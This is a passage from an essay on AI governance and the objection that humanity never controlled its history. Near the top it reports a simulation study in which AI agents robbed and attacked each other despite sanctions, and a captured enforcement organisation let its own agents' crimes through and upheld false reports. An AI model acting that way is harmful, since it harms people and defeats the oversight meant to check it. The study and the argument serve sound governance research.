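Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found something similar in a simulated town where agents could rob, threaten or attack each other. Agents typically committed another crime within one hour of game time after being sanctioned. One agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and carried on. When the software instead blocked harmful actions before they took effect, no crimes occurred.

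These results suggest that penalties should fall on principals. An agent that follows its instructions will keep breaking a rule if told to, even if it is penalized. Fining a freight firm can deter violations because the owner pays the fine and can change what the AI does. Individual control is valuable here because it means there is a principal who can be fined.

### Who controls the authority

An authority that can bind every AI system is dangerous if a few people take control of it. Suppose the largest broker gains influence over the freight regulator and gets it to require a review that no other broker can afford. Every firm obeys the rule and every AI obeys its firm, yet one owner controls the outcome. Obedient AI could make such a takeover harder to resist, because the regulator's inspectors might be AIs that never refuse an order.

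Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a small version of this problem. They divided the town's ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the system that blocked crimes and judged complaints. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own side and rejected all 42 complaints about them. It also upheld all 55 false reports it had made against innocent agents.

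The researchers then gave every organisation a copy of the records and let an action take effect only if the other organisations' computers accepted it. The same cheating achieved nothing in five runs. However, the researchers scripted the cheating and had only one organisation cheat at a time, and two of the three researchers had designed the record system they were testing. The protection would presumably be weaker if two of the three organisations conspired. Requiring the others' acceptance also gives each organisation a veto over the others' actions, which prevents abuse but could halt useful work.

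The agents did not defend themselves against the captured authority. Victims filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although no complaint had succeeded, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. Human users who relied on these agents for protection would have had to notice the problem and replace the authority themselves.

Human institutions guard against capture through measures such as independent appeals, published reasons for decisions and limited terms of office. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* recommends several of these for AI agents but warns that an appeal body can share the bias of the body it is meant to correct. Choosing officials by past performance can also gradually concentrate power among those who already have it.

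Binding every system therefore conflicts to some extent with keeping the power to revise, because a rule that nobody can escape is also harder to resist if the people in charge of it abuse it. Making the authority narrow can reduce the conflict. The exchange's automatic rule applied to all its traders but could only pause trading for five seconds, so capturing it would have been worth little. A freight regulator that could only check for human review would be fairly safe for the same reason. An office able to stop or redirect any AI system in the world would be far more tempting to capture, and its leaders might be very hard to remove if the courts, the police and the press all depended on AI that the office could switch off.

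## The historical objection that humanity never controlled outcomes

For most of history, no institution came close to meeting the six conditions for collective control. This suggests an objection to the worry about obedient AI. Nobody chose agriculture, industrialisation, or the First World War in the form it took. If humanity has never controlled its own history, its lack of control in a world of obedient AIs would be nothing new.

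The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel states the historical premise in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*. He writes that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states, slavery and stricter hierarchies would follow. People didn't meaningfully choose the modern world either, or even understand how it was coming about. He thinks that while competition or random drift remains strong, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". Do the Math's *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022) compares humanity to children on an amusement park ride with "an ornamental steering wheel".

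People who accept this history can conclude that collective control never existed, so AI cannot take it away. They can instead conclude that people have had some control, and that AI will not reduce it.

### How agriculture and the war happened

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi explains how farming could spread without anyone choosing it. Farming produces more food than foraging from the same land, so it supports more people. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. When the two groups fight over land, the farmers usually win, and the foragers have to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, so most people would probably have refused the change if they could have decided together.

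The First World War was different, because governments deliberately declared it. Assadi suggests that the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria might have held back if they had understood that they were starting a total war rather than a limited one. Truthful AI advisers might have helped them. Such advisers would have helped the foragers much less, because the foragers could see that the farmers were winning and still had no way to stop it.

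In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) collects 14 examples of such traps, from arms races to cancer, and calls the force behind them Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem. In one example, rats on a crowded island compete for food. The rats that give up art have more time to find food, so they outbreed the rest until no rat makes art. Each rat would prefer an island with fewer rats and more art, but no rat can create one alone.

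Alexander agrees with the objection that humanity did not control much of its history, but he disagrees that this lack of control is harmless. He hopes that humanity can create a "Gardener", a power strong enough to stop the competition and promote human values.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish. It suggests that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish, but that depends on how much harm the selfish choice does. People who care about a stranger's loss one-twentieth as much as their own will hold back only when others would lose more than 20 times what they themselves would gain. A freight broker who drops human review gains 1 while the other nine firms lose 2 in total, so this much kindness would not stop the broker.

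In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the economist Robin Hanson says he once thought directing global change would require a world government. He now thinks elites everywhere share so much culture that their governments adopt similar policies without one. But he also thinks cultures improve by competing, so he expects a single world culture to decay and others to replace it. Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* is an interview about this idea.

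Hanson thinks humanity can make some decisions together, but that the shared culture that makes this possible will not last. The post gives no evidence that this culture will decay. If Hanson is right, people do have some collective control to lose, but they may lose it for reasons other than AI.

### Technological determinism

The objection is related to technological determinism, the older view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society regardless of what people want. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Marx's first example is doubtful. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites research by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills, because they could collect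 dues more easily from peasants who used a central water mill.

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended a milder version. He argued that productive technologies appear in a roughly fixed order, and offered three pieces of evidence: different people often make the same invention at about the same time, technology rarely advances in leaps, and experts can predict its general direction. A society also needs the right skills and industries to build a technology. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine wasn't possible until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

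Heilbroner did not regard this as proof, and he recommended a "soft determinism" about technology's effect on society. He also explained why technology seems to advance on its own. In a market economy it spreads because it is profitable, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries the prevailing belief in free markets discouraged governments from interfering. He called determinism a problem of an era in which the means of controlling technology "are still rudimentary", and he thought it would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. He therefore treated the lack of control as a condition of a period that could end.

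The French thinker Jacques Ellul went further and held that technology had largely become autonomous. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined that idea critically in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner also wrote of "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio describes as people adjusting their ends to fit the technical means they have. For example, a freight firm that started using AI to get sound contracts might come to judge its contracts by how quickly the AI signs them.

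Winner rejected determinism as too sweeping. According to the course notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he preferred the term "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. In his view, people enter a kind of social contract with each new technology and learn its terms only after signing. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Ellul's because people could learn the terms before they sign.

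Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply a much harder determinism to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argue that barriers can only delay it. As evidence, they note that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to make aluminium in 1886, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish both developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy with no contact for over 10,000 years.

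Barnett and his co-authors acknowledge that many countries restrict nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They argue that human cloning, an apparent counterexample, would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. Since AI that replaces workers would give large advantages quickly, they conclude that somebody will build it.

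In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects to the Mechanize argument that people don't always adopt an efficient technology they know about. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He also argues that governments made renewable energy competitive by paying for it long before it was profitable. His most serious complaint is that no evidence could refute the Mechanize argument, because if people hold a technology back, the argument's defenders can always say that the technology did not offer a decisive advantage. This complaint seems partly fair, though the argument would be testable if its defenders listed the decisive technologies in advance.

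Even if history could have gone differently, it does not follow that humanity chose how it went. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* points out that household refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers bought. Gas refrigerators were possible, so the result was not inevitable. But an industry with a commercial interest brought it about, which shows at most that some people had control. Similarly, *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that its results can vary and that powerful people have more influence over them than others do.

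Even if the order of inventions is fixed, people might still control how they use them. Barnett and colleagues concede that even for a decisive technology, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." Regulating a technology's use is one way to steer its effects.

### What the objection concedes

Anyone who says that humanity never had collective control accepts that individual control does not add up to it. Farmers controlled their ploughs, and factory owners could stop their looms. If obedient tools were enough for collective control, humanity would have had it for thousands of years. This objection therefore cannot support the argument that obedient AI will keep humans in control, though it can make that argument's failure seem less important.

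Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what the changes nobody chose were like. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* notes that mortality rose sharply in the mid-nineteenth century, especially among children, in what historians call the "urban penalty". Better sanitation later offset some of the increase. Someone in 1800 would have had good reason to worry about the coming changes, even after learning that they were nothing new.

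People can also lose things other than collective control. Garfinkel doesn't dismiss the danger of AI. He argues that "losing control of our future" is a poor description of it, and offers three alternatives:

- Even the most powerful people may have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them.
- People may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity may miss a rare opportunity to take control through strong coordination.

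Garfinkel illustrates the loss of personal influence with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have much less control over their own lives.

He adds that all three outcomes are possible even if AI systems do roughly what their users intend. He compares the missed opportunity to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. That plan failed much more because of politics than because of how engineers designed the technology. One commenter made a stronger claim about the opportunity, arguing that if AI will take control of the future one way or another, the transition may be humanity's first and last chance to take control.

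Assadi offers a way to estimate how likely humanity is to miss that chance. He uses "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Three things could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or defences so good that communities can safely ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability P is at least:

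P ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

Each of the later probabilities assumes that the earlier conditions are absent. Someone who put the three probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 would get a minimum of about 0.34. The true figure could be higher, because the three protections make an evolutionary future avoidable but don't guarantee that people avoid it. Assadi wants to show that a person must be very confident that at least one of these protections will exist before dismissing the danger, and he does not argue for any particular figures.

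### Smallpox, the ozone layer and nuclear tests

The claim that collective control never existed is false if it means that people have never steered a large-scale outcome together. Smallpox was infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against the disease in 1967. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each patient, which let them stop outbreaks without vaccinating everyone. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

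This was possible because the vaccine was cheap and worked well, patients had an obvious rash, and the virus had no animal host. The United States and the Soviet Union also both supported the campaign at the height of the Cold War, and neither would have gained by keeping smallpox in circulation.

The Montreal Protocol had to overcome stronger interests, because companies profited from the chemicals it restricted. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol in 1987. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century, but governments soon strengthened it to a complete phase-out. Every country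 eventually joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so leaving was costly. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a couple of years. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. This was collective control in a fairly full sense, because people could detect a problem, agree on a response and later revise it.

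Limits on nuclear testing are the hardest of the three cases, since they involved a decisive military technology. Nuclear powers carried out about 178 tests in 1962, and fallout was reaching people far from the test sites. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Three governments were enough to make a large difference because they had carried out nearly all the tests, and each could detect the others' atmospheric explosions from abroad. France and China did not sign, but France stopped testing above ground after 1974 and China after 1980.

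The treaty allowed underground tests, partly because the governments could not agree on the inspections needed to verify a ban. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, so the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop anyone from developing new weapons. A 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions has still not entered into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out nuclear tests in the first 25 years of this century, and it carried out six.

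These cases refute the strongest form of the objection but fit the more careful one quite well. Barnett and colleagues expect that people can restrict a technology when they have a good substitute. Industry found substitutes for CFCs, and underground tests could replace atmospheric ones. No country gave up a decisive advantage in any of the three cases. An agreement not to automate most human work would probably require countries to give one up, so the success of the Montreal Protocol is only weak evidence that they could make such an agreement. A narrower rule, such as one requiring human review of certain contracts, would be more like the protocol.

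Global successes like these are rare. Smallpox is still the only human disease people have eradicated. A similar campaign against polio began in 1988 and missed its target of finishing by 2000. Countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1997, but by 2024 the world was emitting roughly 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it had that year. Three famous successes also can't show how often such attempts work, because people remember them for having worked.

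Joint steering is much more common on a small scale. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. *On the emergence of history's reins* treats steering as a matter of degree. People are fairly good at it on small and medium scales and poor at it on the largest, where they lack foresight and coordination and often care more about the near future. The essay lists attempts at large-scale steering, such as the American constitution and the abolition of slavery, and notes that all of them had important effects nobody expected.

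### Whether AI would reduce the control people have

If people have some control, the objection depends on predicting that AI will leave it intact. Hanson comes close to this prediction in a passage quoted in the discussion of Garfinkel's post. He sees no reason why people who worry about changing values should focus on AI, because human culture can already produce a very wide range of values. Garfinkel replied that human biology strongly favours certain values, and that AI systems need not share this bias. His reply is weaker if every AI obeys a human, because the AIs would still serve human values. The danger would then come from competition between the people giving the orders.

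Competition could leave people less room to act on their values even if those values never changed. *On the emergence of history's reins* points out that a company today can survive while serving its owners' and employees' values, partly because its competitors are inefficient too. Suppose a company's costs are 10% below those of its nearest rival. It can spend almost all of that difference on something its owners care about, such as human review, and still match the rival's prices. If AI brings every rival's costs to within 1% of the company's, it can spend only about a tenth as much. The essay also predicts that AI will improve foresight and make negotiation easier, which would help people shape outcomes, but it does not say which effect will be larger.

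Critics of the prediction say AI differs from earlier technologies in three ways. Societies have so far needed human work and consent, changed at human speed, and often been able to reverse course.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that past systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people. Most states still depend on citizens paying taxes without constant coercion. They add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

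History suggests that this dependence did more to limit how badly rulers could treat people than to give people control over outcomes. Every early farming society needed human labour, but its farmers had no say in whether farming spread. Losing that limit would still be serious, because citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power they had left. A determinist has particular reason to fear this loss. *Water Above the Ocean*, which accepts a form of technological determinism, says that this is "exactly why" AI is a concern.

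A fall in workers' share of income would be some evidence that AI is weakening this dependence. In the United States, workers' share of business output fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But that share has been falling since around 2000, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Better evidence would be how much work a strike can still stop. If a strike by a port's staff once halted 90% of its cargo and now halts 10%, the staff have lost most of their bargaining power, even if nobody has cut their wages. The same test would work for tax offices and police forces, and measure consent more directly than wages do.

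The speed of a change matters only to societies that can respond to it. Farming took thousands of years to spread, but the slow pace did not help foragers who had no way to coordinate. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning, while the damage was still reversible. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could spread harmful ideas faster than people develop "cultural antibodies" like those they have slowly built up against spam and online propaganda.

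To test this, researchers could compare how long a harm takes to become hard to reverse with how long institutions take to notice it and act. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. A delay of more than three years is normal for a major law, but it would be too long for a harm that became hard to reverse within a year. This example is evidence of how slowly institutions move, but not of how quickly harm from AI becomes hard to reverse, which matters more and is much more difficult to measure. Rules that people set in advance can also work at machine speed, as the exchange's five-second halt did in 2010.

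People's ability to reverse course has varied widely. Once farming had let a valley's population grow tenfold, its people could not all go back to foraging. But countries that had put lead in petrol since the 1920s gradually banned it, and the last one stopped selling it for cars in 2021. AI would weaken this ability if organisations that wanted to take work back from it no longer had the skills or the money to do so. In 2025 the payments company Klarna, which had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, began recruiting people for customer service again because quality had suffered. Klarna could reverse course without its rivals' agreement, though. A harder test would be whether a whole industry could bring people back when no firm could afford to do so first.
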